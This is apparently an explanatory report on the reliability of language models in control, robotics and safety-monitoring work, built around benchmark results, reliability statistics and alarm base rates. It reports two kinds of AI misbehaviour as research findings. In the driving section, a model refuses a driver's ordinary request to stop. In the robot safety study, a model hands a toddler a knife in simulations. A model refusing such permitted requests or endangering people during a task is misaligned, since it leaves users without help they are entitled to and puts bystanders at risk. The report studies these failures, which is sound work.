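A mistake can also persist without causing others, as Serval (2026) found in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*. Qwen3-8B, answering without reasoning, numbered 400 ledger records as it processed them. Without interference, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps over 20 runs. When Serval added 10 to one of the numbers in its history, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When every later message included the last correct count, it returned to the right number within two steps. Inserting irrelevant text before each record also made it miscount in every run. A harness can easily keep a count like this itself and supply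 the exact value.

There is less direct evidence about self-conditioning in the newest models, but errors still spread in their work. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) tested agents on long data analyses. Problems specific to long tasks caused 52% of GPT-5.4's failures and 69% of Kimi-K2.6's. The most common of these was an earlier wrong result that affected later steps.

Harder tasks produce more mistakes, which can make it look as if one error leads to another even when it doesn't. Comparing repeated attempts by the same model at the same task avoids this problem. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) uses runs from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 leading models attempted 108 tasks three times each. In 515 of 2,286 model-task pairs, the model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite a finding from repeated Toolathlon runs that after a tool call outside the usual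 successful path, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too. Leaving that path isn't always a mistake, but the finding suggests that agents that leave it tend not to return.

### Carrying four numbers through 196 calls

MD5 is an algorithm that turns a message into a 32-character digest. It starts with four numbers and changes them over 64 rounds. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-120b carry out MD5 with a tool for each operation. The tools did the arithmetic, so the model only had to call them in the right order, pass on the right numbers, and rearrange the four numbers after each round. This takes three calls per round and four more to start and finish, or 196 in total. One wrong number makes the digest wrong, and the model can't get the right digest by guessing.

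Pai and Xian logged 105 sessions at one provider, Fireworks. Of these, 34 produced a digest, and 21 of those digests (62%) were right. In some of the other 71 sessions the model looped or stopped early, and others were development runs that the experimenters aborted. The model's success rate was therefore between 20% and 62%. At a second provider, Groq, both completed digests were wrong.

If the p^n rule held, a success rate of 62% would mean that the model got 99.75% of its calls right, and a rate of 20% would mean 99.2%. But the mistakes were clustered in ways that an average accuracy per call would not show. Nearly half of the Fireworks sessions without a digest stopped within the first 24 calls. Seven long runs skipped the same eight rounds, 40 to 47, which no successful run did.

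Success depended most on whether the harness returned the model's earlier reasoning to it at each turn. gpt-oss-120b writes its reasoning in a separate channel, which some providers pass back and others reject. Without this earlier reasoning, the same model with the same instructions usually failed within 12 to 24 calls. Copying the same text into the model's visible messages didn't help. The reasoning probably served as working notes on which number belonged where, and the model seems to use such notes only when they appear in the reasoning channel.

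This is compatible with Sinha and colleagues' finding that models did better when they could see only the most recent turns, because the latest total in their task contains everything the model needs. Older turns add only length and possible mistakes. An engineer should keep the text that holds the current state and remove what the model no longer needs.

Pai and Xian also replaced the exact tools with a second copy of the model, the worker, which did the arithmetic itself. The worker answered each request three times, and the harness used the majority answer. The worker typically erred by adding correctly but then subtracting the wrong multiple of 2^32, and a second or third attempt usually got this right. If each attempt were wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, at least two of three would be wrong about 0.03% of the time. The chance of getting 196 requests in a row right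 would then be 94%, compared with 14% with one attempt per request.

Voting works only if the attempts make different mistakes. In most failures, the first copy of the model passed on a wrong number and all three attempts worked from it, so even perfect arithmetic could not have corrected the result. Sinha and colleagues found that voting helped only slightly with their running total.

The experiment shows that a model using only about 5.5 billion parameters per token can carry exact information through 196 dependent steps. But nobody should depend on it to do so, because 13 of the 34 completed runs ended with a wrong digest that looked just like a right one, and an ordinary program does the same job perfectly.

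### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Kirmayr, Stappen and André (2026) measured the difference in *CAR-bench*, a test of in-car assistants. The assistant talks to a simulated driver, uses 58 tools for functions such as navigation, windows and lights, and has to follow 19 rules. Some requests are impossible because the researchers removed a necessary tool or piece of information, and the assistant should admit that it can't fulfil them. Others are ambiguous, and it should find out what the driver wants before it acts. Each model attempted every task three times. The table shows GPT-5's results.

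| Type of request | Average attempt (%) | At least one of three (%) | All three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76 | 88 | 66 |
| Impossible | 74 | 82 | 60 |
| Ambiguous | 46 | 68 | 36 |

GPT-5 succeeded all three times on about a third of the ambiguous requests, failed all three times on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A reader could not predict the last two columns from the average alone. If GPT-5 had a 46% chance of success on every ambiguous request, it would succeed at least once on 84% of them and all three times on only 10%.

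The inconsistent third is the most worrying for control, because one successful test would make those tasks look safe. GPT-5 could follow the rule to check the weather before opening the sunroof, but it didn't always do so. Kirmayr and colleagues attribute about 90% of its failures on ambiguous requests to acting too soon. Mistakes by the simulated driver also made the results somewhat worse. In a check with five attempts per task, these mistakes alone kept GPT-5 from succeeding on all five attempts for 4 of the 50 ambiguous requests.

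Newer models have improved on this test. *GRADUS* (2026) reports that a specially trained model completed 71% of CAR-bench tasks on all three attempts, compared with 64% for the leading general-purpose model in its comparison.

A larger study, *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), tested recent models on 507 office tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, with 20 attempts per task. A program then checked the company's records, so an agent that changed the wrong record failed even if it reported success.

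| Model | Average attempt (%) | All 20 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5 | 47.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3 | 46.9 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4 | 17.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7 | 10.9 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 look equally good by average success rate, but Astra succeeded on every attempt at more than twice as many tasks. Its failures are also more predictable, because its average is so low that it must fail repeatedly on many of the remaining tasks. An engineer can find those tasks in testing and assign them to somebody else. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once on 89.4% of tasks, which would be impressive if a person could pick out the successful attempt.

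The gap between what a model can do once and what it can do every time is sometimes small. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a test of how fast agents operate a computer, GPT-6 Astra completed 42 of 50 tasks in all five runs and failed six every time, so its results varied on only two. On the harder programming tasks in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), Astra earned full marks at least once on 36 tasks but all five times on only 15. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks and every time on nine. For tasks like these, Claude is the better choice if somebody can test several attempts and keep the best, and Astra is better if the first attempt has to be right.

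*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, February 2026) tested 15 models and concluded that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Astra's results on computer tasks suggest that this is no longer true everywhere, but its programming results show that consistency still depends heavily on the kind of task.

### How many trials it takes

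Even 20 successes out of 20 is weak evidence of reliability. If a system fails with probability f on each trial, it gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − f)^n, which is the p^n rule again. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, statisticians set this probability to 5% and solve for f. For large n, the answer is

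f ≈ 3/n

If a model succeeds 20 times out of 20 on a task, the exact 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 14%. If it succeeds three times out of three, as in CAR-bench, the bound is 63%.

After 500 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/500, or 0.6%. That might be good enough for an assistant that drafts letters. But the trials can't rule out a failure rate of 0.6%, and at that rate a tank controller that makes one decision a minute would make almost nine mistakes a day.

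Suppose a car's target is no more than one serious failure per 100 million miles. Engineers would need 300 million miles without a serious failure to show this with 95% confidence. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take almost 14 years to cover that distance. If one failure occurred, the distance required would rise to about 474 million miles. Waymo's fleet has driven on this scale, but few developers of language-model controllers could do the same.

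The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Five hundred days of trials in sunny weather provide little evidence of how a system will perform in a flood. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of methods, recommends adding tests under difficult conditions, such as faulty tools, corrupted memory or bad weather. These tests find failures sooner, but the failure rate they measure isn't the rate in ordinary use.

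A count of failures also means little without knowing how much the system was used. In California road tests between December 2017 and November 2019, Waymo recorded 224 disengagements, in which a car left autonomous mode, and Zoox recorded 58, but Zoox's rate per mile was seven times Waymo's.

Engineers can sometimes reach a very low failure rate by combining parts. If a model and a backup float each fail once in a thousand times, and their failures are independent, they fail together once in a million. The review warns against multiplying rates this way without evidence of independence. If the model and the backup rely on the same level sensor, one broken sensor can cause both to fail.

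### Safety standards and changing models

Car makers can't rely on road miles alone, so they also build a safety argument, which divides a claim such as "the steering responds in time" into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Feakins, Habli and colleagues attempted this for language models in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (June 2026). They applied ISO 21448 to latency, since that standard covers hazards that arise when a system is too limited for its job even though nothing has broken. They also used ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles, including whether the system does what people intend.

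Researchers tested four models in Talk2Drive, a research program that turns a driver's spoken request into a command for the car. Each model received 30 requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the fastest, averaging 1.8 seconds from speech to command. A car moving at 30 metres per second travels about 55 metres in that time. GPT-5.2 averaged 3.1 seconds and Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 3.7. Gemini 3 Flash Preview once took 105 seconds, in which a car at the same speed would travel more than three kilometres. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it couldn't assist with that request.

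The models chose the same command as a simple keyword program in 57% to 70% of cases, but this doesn't measure their accuracy, because the keyword program made mistakes. For example, it responded to "Please speed up" by changing lanes. Thirty requests can show that a dangerous refusal is possible but not how often it happens, since a model that handled all 30 correctly could still fail almost 10% of the time. Feakins and colleagues also conclude that models which reason before answering are entirely unsuitable for cars. That conclusion is too strong, because FlashDrive's model writes a short piece of reasoning in 45 milliseconds.

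Their stronger, more general point is that a company using a general-purpose model from an AI laboratory can't produce much of the evidence that a safety argument usually needs. Car makers normally control how engineers build and test a component, from the training data onwards, but here the company controls neither the data nor the training. It has to rely more on choosing the model carefully, testing it in the vehicle and monitoring it in use.

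Updates can invalidate that evidence. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* argues that a failure rate applies to a specific version of the whole tested system, not just the model. If the laboratory changes the model after 300 million flawless miles, those miles were driven with the old version. The new version may well be safer, but that isn't guaranteed. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, performed much worse on long inputs than its predecessor. Unless engineers can show that the change doesn't affect safety, they have to start counting miles again.

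An unchanged model can still behave differently when the software around it changes, as gpt-oss-120b did when its reasoning was missing from the context. A car maker can prevent such unexpected changes by running a fixed version of an open model on its own hardware. But if that version turns out to have a dangerous fault, the company has to fix it and test the corrected version separately.

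## Tool use: which limits it removes and which remain

How much a tool helps depends on how much of the job each call covers. In Pai and Xian's MD5 runs, exact tools did all the arithmetic, but the model still had to make 196 calls correctly, and many runs ended with a wrong digest. An engineer who only wanted the digest would give the model one tool that computes it from the message, so the model would have one call to get right instead of 196.

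### What a program can take over

In the warehouse with five drums, too, a short program can follow 1,000 swaps in a fraction of a second, while a model would need almost eight minutes to write them out. The program stays the same length however long the log grows. Because the program does the tracking, the limit on what a transformer can track in one pass no longer matters.

The program needs the swaps in a format it can read. If the forklift drivers write their log in ordinary sentences, the model has to translate each one into a pair of bay numbers. If it has a 99.9% chance of translating each sentence correctly, the chance that all 1,000 are right is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the exact program would usually produce a wrong answer. If the drivers instead enter the two bay numbers in a form, ordinary code can read the log without the model.

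Each of the limits in the earlier sections divides in a similar way.

| Limit | What a tool can do | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Long chains of exact steps | Compute the result | Choose the right program and pass it the right values |
| State tracking | Store the current state | Record every change, and check the state before acting |
| Long contexts | Return only the relevant lines | Ask for the right lines and notice if some are missing |
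| Delay | Act between the model's decisions | Choose the rule, and replace it when it stops fitting |
| Perception | Measure a distance or direction | Decide what to measure and what the number means |

Mouseli and Moayedi's small model moved locked files even when given an accurate table of locks. Engineers can prevent this by making the file system reject any command to move a locked file. The model can still waste time on such commands, but it can't move the files.

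Looking things up also takes time, and earlier results can go stale. A model that checks the water level, the valve and the maintenance log one after another, at 5 seconds per call, spends 15 seconds before it starts to decide, and by then the first reading is at least 10 seconds old. A harness can reduce the delay by fetching all three at once.

### Finding the facts in a larger and larger record

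In *LOCA-bench*, Zeng, Huang and He (2026) measured how well agents perform as their tools give access to more information. They adapted 15 office tasks that use simulated email, calendars, spreadsheets, databases and online shops. In one task, the agent has to find a student's final exams in course announcements and emails and list them in a spreadsheet. Each task's instructions stay the same while a generator adds courses, messages or products.

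The researchers measured the size of each environment by counting the tokens in everything the agent would need to read. They ran 75 trials at each size, and a program checked the final result. The table shows the percentage of trials in which the agent completed the task.

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0 | 84.0 | 65.3 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
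| GPT-5.2 | 72.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78.7 | 61.3 | 45.3 | 10.7 | 6.7 |

Length doesn't explain the whole decline, because a larger environment also has more exams to find and copy, which gives a model more chances to make a mistake. Claude's context window held only 200,000 tokens and DeepSeek's 130,000, so the harness had to cut off older text in the longest runs. Gemini's success rate still fell from 64.0% to 17.3%, even though it could read more than a million tokens. These models date from late 2025, and newer ones are much better at finding passages in long texts, so they would probably do better here.

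One agent had to list every product that met certain criteria. It fetched the first 100, found no match and stopped, although the shop had more than 200. A plant controller that did the same could conclude that no valve was open when the open valve was on the second page of results. Another agent correctly read a machine's vibration as 1.61 and later wrote it down as 2.46. Once the environments passed about 96,000 tokens, most agents made no more tool calls as the data grew, so they examined a shrinking share of it.

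Zeng and colleagues then tried six ways of managing the context, all at 128,000 tokens. One deletes old tool results, another deletes old reasoning, and a third replaces the history with a summary. A fourth tells the model how much space it has left, and a fifth gives it a memory tool for saving notes in files. In the last, programmatic tool calling, the model writes a program that calls the tools and returns only the final result.

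| Method | GPT-5.2 (%) | Gemini 3 Flash (%) | DeepSeek V3.2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No management | 38.7 | 21.3 | 10.7 |
| Delete old tool results | 40.0 | 24.0 | 12.0 |
| Delete old reasoning | 37.3 | 28.0 | 12.0 |
| Summarise the history | 36.0 | 24.0 | 13.3 |
| Show the remaining space | 41.3 | 33.3 | 4.0 |
| Save notes in files | 44.0 | 30.7 | 8.0 |
| Call tools from a program | 49.3 | 30.7 | 24.0 |

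A single trial accounts for 1.3 points, so the small differences mean little. Programs gave the most consistent improvement. A program can go through every page of a shop's catalogue without putting the pages in the model's context. But programs recovered only a fifth to a third of the accuracy that these models had lost as the context grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

How well a tool works also depends on its implementation. Programmatic tool calling raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 34.0% to 40.0% with Zeng and colleagues' implementation and to 49.3% with Anthropic's. When Zeng's team ran the same model in Anthropic's more elaborate agent harness, its score fell to 26.7%. That harness encourages the model to delegate work to copies of itself, and in some runs Claude started many copies without giving them the tools they needed.

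### A rule written in advance

Managing the context doesn't help a model whose answer comes too late. Suppose the water in a tank is rising at 1 centimetre per second and is 15 centimetres from the top. The tank will overflow in 15 seconds, so a model that takes 19 seconds to decide to close the inlet valve can't prevent it, even if the valve closes instantly.

The same model could have written a rule an hour earlier:

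*close the inlet valve when the water is within 10 cm of the brim*

A cheap controller can read the level ten times per second and apply the rule. It closes the valve after five seconds, when the water is at most a millimetre past the mark. The model still takes 19 seconds to reason, but it finishes before the tank starts to fill.

The rule works only in the conditions its author had in mind. Suppose the valve takes 6 seconds to close and water keeps coming in at the full rate until it does. Readings are a tenth of a second apart, so the water can keep rising for up to 6.1 seconds after it passes the mark. At 1 centimetre per second, it rises up to 6.1 centimetres, which leaves at least 3.9 of the 10 centimetres above the mark. At 2 centimetres per second, it rises up to 12.2 centimetres and the tank overflows.

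A better rule has the controller calculate the rate and close the valve when the remaining distance falls to

6.1r + 2 centimetres

This handles both rates with at least 2 centimetres to spare. It still fails if the inflow doubles just after the valve starts to close, because the controller has already done everything the rule allows. It also fails if the level sensor sticks at 15 centimetres or a crew has disconnected the valve. The rule would also close the valve even if that forced the water into a neighbouring tank of acid.

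A model could recognise some of these situations and write a new rule, but that would take another 19 seconds. For sudden changes, somebody has to decide beforehand what the controller does when it can't trust its readings. The model is more useful for slow changes, such as a forecast of heavy rain, which give it time to lower the target level.

### Robots at different levels of control

In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) compared how models perform when they move a machine themselves and when they write the rule that controls it. They gave twelve models control of several bodies. The simplest were toys, such as a pendulum to be balanced upright. The others included a robot dog (the Unitree Go2), a humanoid with 29 joints (the Unitree G1), and a robot arm in a simulated kitchen.

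A model could control these bodies in four ways. Under direct control, it chose each movement, which for the legged robots meant setting the forces at the joints. Under programmatic control, it wrote a controller in Python. It could also train a small neural network through trial and error, or give instructions to a network that someone else had trained to move the robot.

Direct control of a legged robot in real time would need about 83 commands per second. Without reasoning, the models produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. Berman and colleagues therefore paused the simulator while the model computed commands or wrote its controller, so the results for legged robots show only what these models could do if they were fast enough to control a real one. They kept the simulator running for the arm, but delay matters less there because the arm is bolted to a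 counter and can't fall over.

Even without time pressure, the models mostly failed when they controlled the joints directly. No model got the humanoid to stand up from the floor with any method. Opus 4.6 could keep the robot dog balanced through direct control but couldn't make it stand up. The best Python controllers balanced the dog for nearly two seconds, which the researchers considered long enough to show stability. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 were far worse than Claude at driving the motors directly but wrote controllers about as good, which suggests that the two tasks require different skills.

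The controllers also depended on practice. In the simple tasks, newer Claude models usually did no better than older ones on their first attempt, but they improved much more on later attempts. The simulator reset after each failure, so this way of learning, like TORSI, requires a simulator.

With the kitchen arm, the model only had to specify where the hand should move next, based on images and force readings. The models completed between 0% and 5.5% of tasks such as putting a plate on the stove, with Claude Mythos Preview doing best. Newer models reached and grasped objects more often, but completing a task requires finding the object, lining up the gripper, holding on and putting the object down in the right place.

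A small measuring tool helped much more than extra images. Berman and colleagues gave the model a cursor it could move to any point in the camera's view to find out what was there and how far away it was. On ten of the kitchen tasks, this raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. Depth maps, which contain similar information for the whole scene, made little difference. For the robot dog, a compass that gave its heading in degrees helped every model tested. These models seem to use an exact number better than a picture they have to work it out from.

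A model can still misread a good measurement. Researchers drew a crosshair at the centre of the view from a real robot dog, and Opus 4.6 used it well to correct the robot's path along a hallway. Later, the model saw a small bin to the left of the crosshair, concluded that the way was clear, and steered the robot into the bin, which it dragged for a couple of metres.

Later systems have had much higher success rates. A Chinese report, 量子位's *英伟达开源机器人Harness！接入GPT-6 Astra一夜刷爆所有基准* (2026), describes ASPIRE, a harness from the chip company NVIDIA. The agent writes a control program, runs it, and checks the record of any failure for the cause, such as a misidentified object or a grip in the wrong place. It then corrects the program and saves methods that work. With GPT-6 Astra, ASPIRE completed 99% of 80 tasks in LIBERO-Pro, a harder set of tests related to Berman and colleagues' kitchen tests.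 This shows that 5.5% was not a lasting limit, but not how much of the improvement came from writing programs, because the model, the tasks and the amount of practice all differ.

### Supervising a controller that already works

Berman and colleagues also paired the language models with MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model that could already move the kitchen arm. MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the language model accepted, changed or replaced it. Every language model did far better this way than by controlling the arm directly.

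But on the 40 standard tasks, every combination of a language model and MolmoAct did worse than MolmoAct alone. The skill came from MolmoAct, and the language model's corrections made the results worse. Mythos Preview did worse than the older Opus 4.5 and 4.6 because it too often overrode MolmoAct's proposals when accepting them would have worked.

The researchers then wrote three new tasks that MolmoAct could never complete alone. Mythos Preview was the only model to solve a substantial share of them, though Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 also did better than MolmoAct. The exact ranking is uncertain because each model had only 36 trials. Mythos Preview's tendency to intervene, which hurt it on familiar tasks, probably helped it here. A good supervisor has to distinguish familiar tasks from ones MolmoAct can't do. The oldest Claude models apparently didn't, because they followed MolmoAct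 about as often when it was failing as when it was competent.

Navigation with the robot dog was similar. A pretrained network handled the walking, and the model set the speed and decided when to turn. The best score on eleven tasks, again from Mythos Preview, was 54 out of 100. The models could find and approach a table, but they lost track of their position in longer tasks. In a real office, none completed a lap of the corridors.

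*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) found better results with a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which did better when it reviewed movements proposed by π0.5, another pretrained robot model, than when it worked alone. Frequent reviews were expensive, and reviewing longer sequences of movements gave better value. Astra did worse at specifying joint angles than at specifying where the hand should go.

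In simulation, these experiments gave Astra successful demonstrations beforehand and allowed it up to ten times the usual number of steps. On RoboDojo, a test of precise work with robot arms, the extra steps roughly tripled its success rate, to 81.9%, because it could detect a failed movement and try again. On real robots, it could not make up for mistakes as easily by taking longer, because of safety, mechanical limits and deadlines, and because some mistakes, such as breaking a glass, can't be undone.

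The researchers also built a prototype test in which the world keeps running while the model reasons. Astra's observations sometimes went out of date before it acted, as in the games. It also lost track of side effects, for example by leaving a refrigerator open. The pretrained controller can move a hand precisely, but it isn't built to keep track of such side effects.

As in the driving systems, engineers can reduce the waiting by calling the large model less often. Le Fil Robotique's *Astra peut-il résoudre RoboMME sans exploser le budget ?* (2026) describes a system for tasks that require memory, such as finding an object that is now hidden. Astra sets an intermediate goal, π0.5 carries it out, and a small vision-language model checks whether the robot has reached it. The robot keeps moving until the small model detects success or something else requires a new goal. The system completed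 79% of its tasks, with an average of 3.6 calls to Astra in 81 seconds, or about one every 22 seconds. The system also depends on the small model, since Astra would move to the next step too early if the small model wrongly detected success.

### The humanoid test

In Artificial Analysis' humanoid test, the models are coding agents that control a simulated Unitree G1 by writing and running programs. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Language models were doing useful work with the same kind of humanoid only four months after Berman and colleagues published their results.

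Astra's results varied widely between tasks. It succeeded every time at playing a tune on a toy piano, adding on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. Those three tasks account for 30 of its 61 successes. Walking to a goal, which every model managed every time, presumably accounts for another ten, which would leave 21 successes in 60 episodes on the other six tasks. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher in 90 episodes, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

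The pattern fits how the work is divided between the program and the model. Once the model has worked out the tune or the sum, a program can repeat the movements exactly, but a shirt changes shape when the robot picks it up, so repeating a fixed movement isn't enough. The tasks are also scored on the final result, such as a dish resting in the rack, and the success criteria for the nine tasks that use the hands don't include a deadline. The score of 61 is therefore good evidence of skill but not of speed.

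Real robots remain harder to control. The robotics company XDOF tested GPT-6.2 Astra 30 times on each of 16 tasks with real two-armed robots. It succeeded 41.2% of the time, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, and was the first model in that test to tie a knot or spread out a T-shirt. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot software, ranks two language models above every system built specifically for robots, but cautions that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

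新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes simulated tests in which four leading language models beat specialised systems at following instructions and understanding space, but all four trailed one specialised system on jobs such as opening doors and pouring. When the testers removed the part of the harness that gave feedback on how far each movement had missed its target, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and the average task took 58 minutes instead of 33. Even 33 minutes is far too slow for most urgent work.

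### Where the reliability comes from

A more precise tool does not correct a model's bad decisions. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first with written questions and then by having the models control a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved safely in writing, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations, and a more precise robot arm would not have prevented this. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so real rates would differ.

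If the model chooses the right action with probability q, and the tool carries it out correctly with probability t, the system succeeds with probability

q × t

If a model makes the right choice 95% of the time, improving the tool's reliability from 99% to 99.999% raises the system's success rate only from about 94% to 95%. Once the tool is nearly perfect, the model's wrong choices cause almost all the remaining failures.

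Tools improve reliability most when they reduce the number of decisions the model has to make. A model that makes one decision a minute to control a tank, with 99% accuracy, makes about 14 mistakes a day. If it writes one rule and a simple controller applies it all day, there is a 1% chance that the rule is wrong, assuming the rule is no harder to get right than a single decision. Engineers can also test the rule on a simulated tank before they use it, which they can't do with decisions the model hasn't made yet. But if they miss a fault, the controller will repeat the mistake whenever the same conditions return.

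## Safety-critical monitoring: detecting rare events in time

The tank also needs a monitor that watches for danger and raises an alarm, because the controller can go wrong. Hospitals, power grids, chemical plants and airports have monitors too. A monitor only has to recognise that something is wrong, but this is hard to do reliably when dangerous moments are rare. Even if a monitor is right 99% of the time, almost all of its alarms can be false.

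### How long a danger goes unreported

In a monitor built around an LLM, the harness collects sensor readings, notes or video frames and turns them into tokens. At regular intervals, the model assesses whether this input shows a danger, and the harness raises an alarm if the model's answer is yes.

Suppose the harness starts a check every T seconds and the model takes L seconds to answer. A danger that begins at a random moment waits T/2 seconds on average for the next check, so

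average delay = T/2 + L

worst delay = T + L

If the model checks every 60 seconds and takes 19 seconds to respond, the alarm comes after 49 seconds on average and 79 seconds at worst. The tank from the earlier example overflows after 30 seconds. Checking every 10 seconds cuts the delay to 24 seconds on average and 29 at worst, just before the overflow, but each check then starts before the previous one has finished, so the harness has to run two at once.

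These figures assume that the model detects the danger at the first check. If it needs a second reading to confirm the danger, the delay grows by another interval, and if a brief event falls between two video frames, the model may miss it entirely. The delay hardly matters for slower dangers such as a serious infection, which usually develops over hours, so a monitor that reports it in 79 seconds is fast enough.

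### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one minute in 10,000 is dangerous, or about one a week. A monitor detects 95% of the dangerous minutes and raises a false alarm in 1% of the safe ones. If p is the share of minutes that are dangerous, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Only 0.94% of the monitor's alarms are real, and it raises about 100 false alarms a week. Detecting every event would raise the share of real alarms only to 0.99%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%.

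Hospital staff who hear too many alarms become desensitised and respond to fewer of them, a problem known as alarm fatigue. *SigmaMedStat* (2026) cites a hospital analysis that found an average of 350 alarms per patient per day, fewer than 7% of them related to real changes in the patient's body. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* reports that nurses sometimes ignore alarms or switch them off, and that the US Food and Drug Administration has attributed deaths to alarm fatigue.

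Estimates of how many alarms are false vary widely. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites a study in which only 15.3% were false, although each patient's equipment produced more than 900 alarms a day. Part of the difference may come from how studies define a false alarm. A brief dip in oxygen sets off a valid alarm, but the dip usually corrects itself within seconds without help from a nurse.

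Conventional detectors also cause alarm fatigue. Many hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. If staff responded to 13% of all alarms without knowing which were real, they would respond to only about 12% of dangers, even with a monitor that detected 95% of them.

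The same article shows how a detection rate can mislead. The Epic model reportedly identified 87% of high-risk patients, but only 53% when it used only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. Some of its apparent skill came from data that reflected a doctor's existing suspicion. Testers should measure a monitor's performance before anyone suspects a problem, because that is when it is most useful.

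### Raising the first alarm

Many monitoring systems track streams of numbers, which LLMs handle poorly without help. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Numeric Anomaly Detection in Power Systems*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested gpt-oss-20b on a simulated power grid. Each sample contained 68 measurements, three of which were off by 15% in the anomalous samples. They prompted the model to report an anomaly if any measurement was at least three standard deviations from its average.

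With only the raw measurements, the model had to guess the averages, so it isn't surprising that it missed 88% of the anomalies. When the prompt gave each measurement's distance from its average in standard deviations, the model only had to look for values of 3 or more, but it still missed 35.5%. One line of code can apply that rule exactly, though some of the anomalies may have been too small for the rule to catch.

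Combining an LLM with a conventional neural network worked much better. The LLM picked out the measurements that looked most relevant, and the network made the decision. Together they detected 96.5% of the anomalies, and 98% of their alarms were real, compared with 80.3% for the network alone. But half of the test samples were anomalous, a far higher share than a power grid would normally produce.

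Tests of airspace monitoring have the same weakness. Darrell, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automated Air Traffic Safety Assessment Around Non-Towered Airports*, gave six models weather reports and transcripts of radio calls between pilots at an airport without a control tower. Of the 94 invented scenarios, 63 were dangerous. The last column of the table applies each system's measured rates to a setting where one case in 1,000 is dangerous.

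| System | Dangers detected (%) | False alarms in safe cases (%) | Real alarms in the test (%) | Real alarms if 1 case in 1,000 is dangerous (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid, LLM with conventional network | 96.5 | 2.0 | 98 | 4.7 |
| Airspace, Qwen 2.5-7B | 98.4 | 6.5 | 97 | 1.5 |
| Airspace, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.8 | 6.5 | 97 | 1.5 |
| Airspace, GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 32.3 | 86 | 0.3 |

GPT-4o missed 9.5% of the dangers in the airspace test. It raised no false alarms, but the test had only 31 safe scenarios, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 9%. The reported figures are each model's best result across several prompts. Adding six worked examples to a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning cut Mistral-7B's accuracy from 90.4% to 36.2%. The models read complete transcripts after the event, so the test doesn't show whether they would have warned the pilots in time.

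*PaSBench-Video* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured when models gave warnings. It tested 13 models on 481 videos that led up to an accident and 259 safe ones, from roads, homes, hospitals and factories. At each moment, a model could use only the video up to that point. A warning counted as well timed if it came after the danger became visible and at least one second before the accident.

Gemini 3.1 Pro gave some warning before 93.6% of the accidents. But its first warning was well timed in only 30.8% of the videos, and it also named the right danger in only 20.0%. No other model did better on this last, strictest measure. Models that scored higher on it also tended to raise more false alarms, which suggests they were mostly warning more often rather than recognising danger better.

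Results depended heavily on the setting. In home videos, Claude Opus 4.7's first warning was well timed 56.2% of the time, and it raised a false alarm in 22.7% of the safe clips. In road videos, those figures were 6.2% and 81.9%. Zhao and colleagues suggest the difference arises because an open flame in a living room is obviously unusual, while traffic just before a crash looks much like any other traffic.

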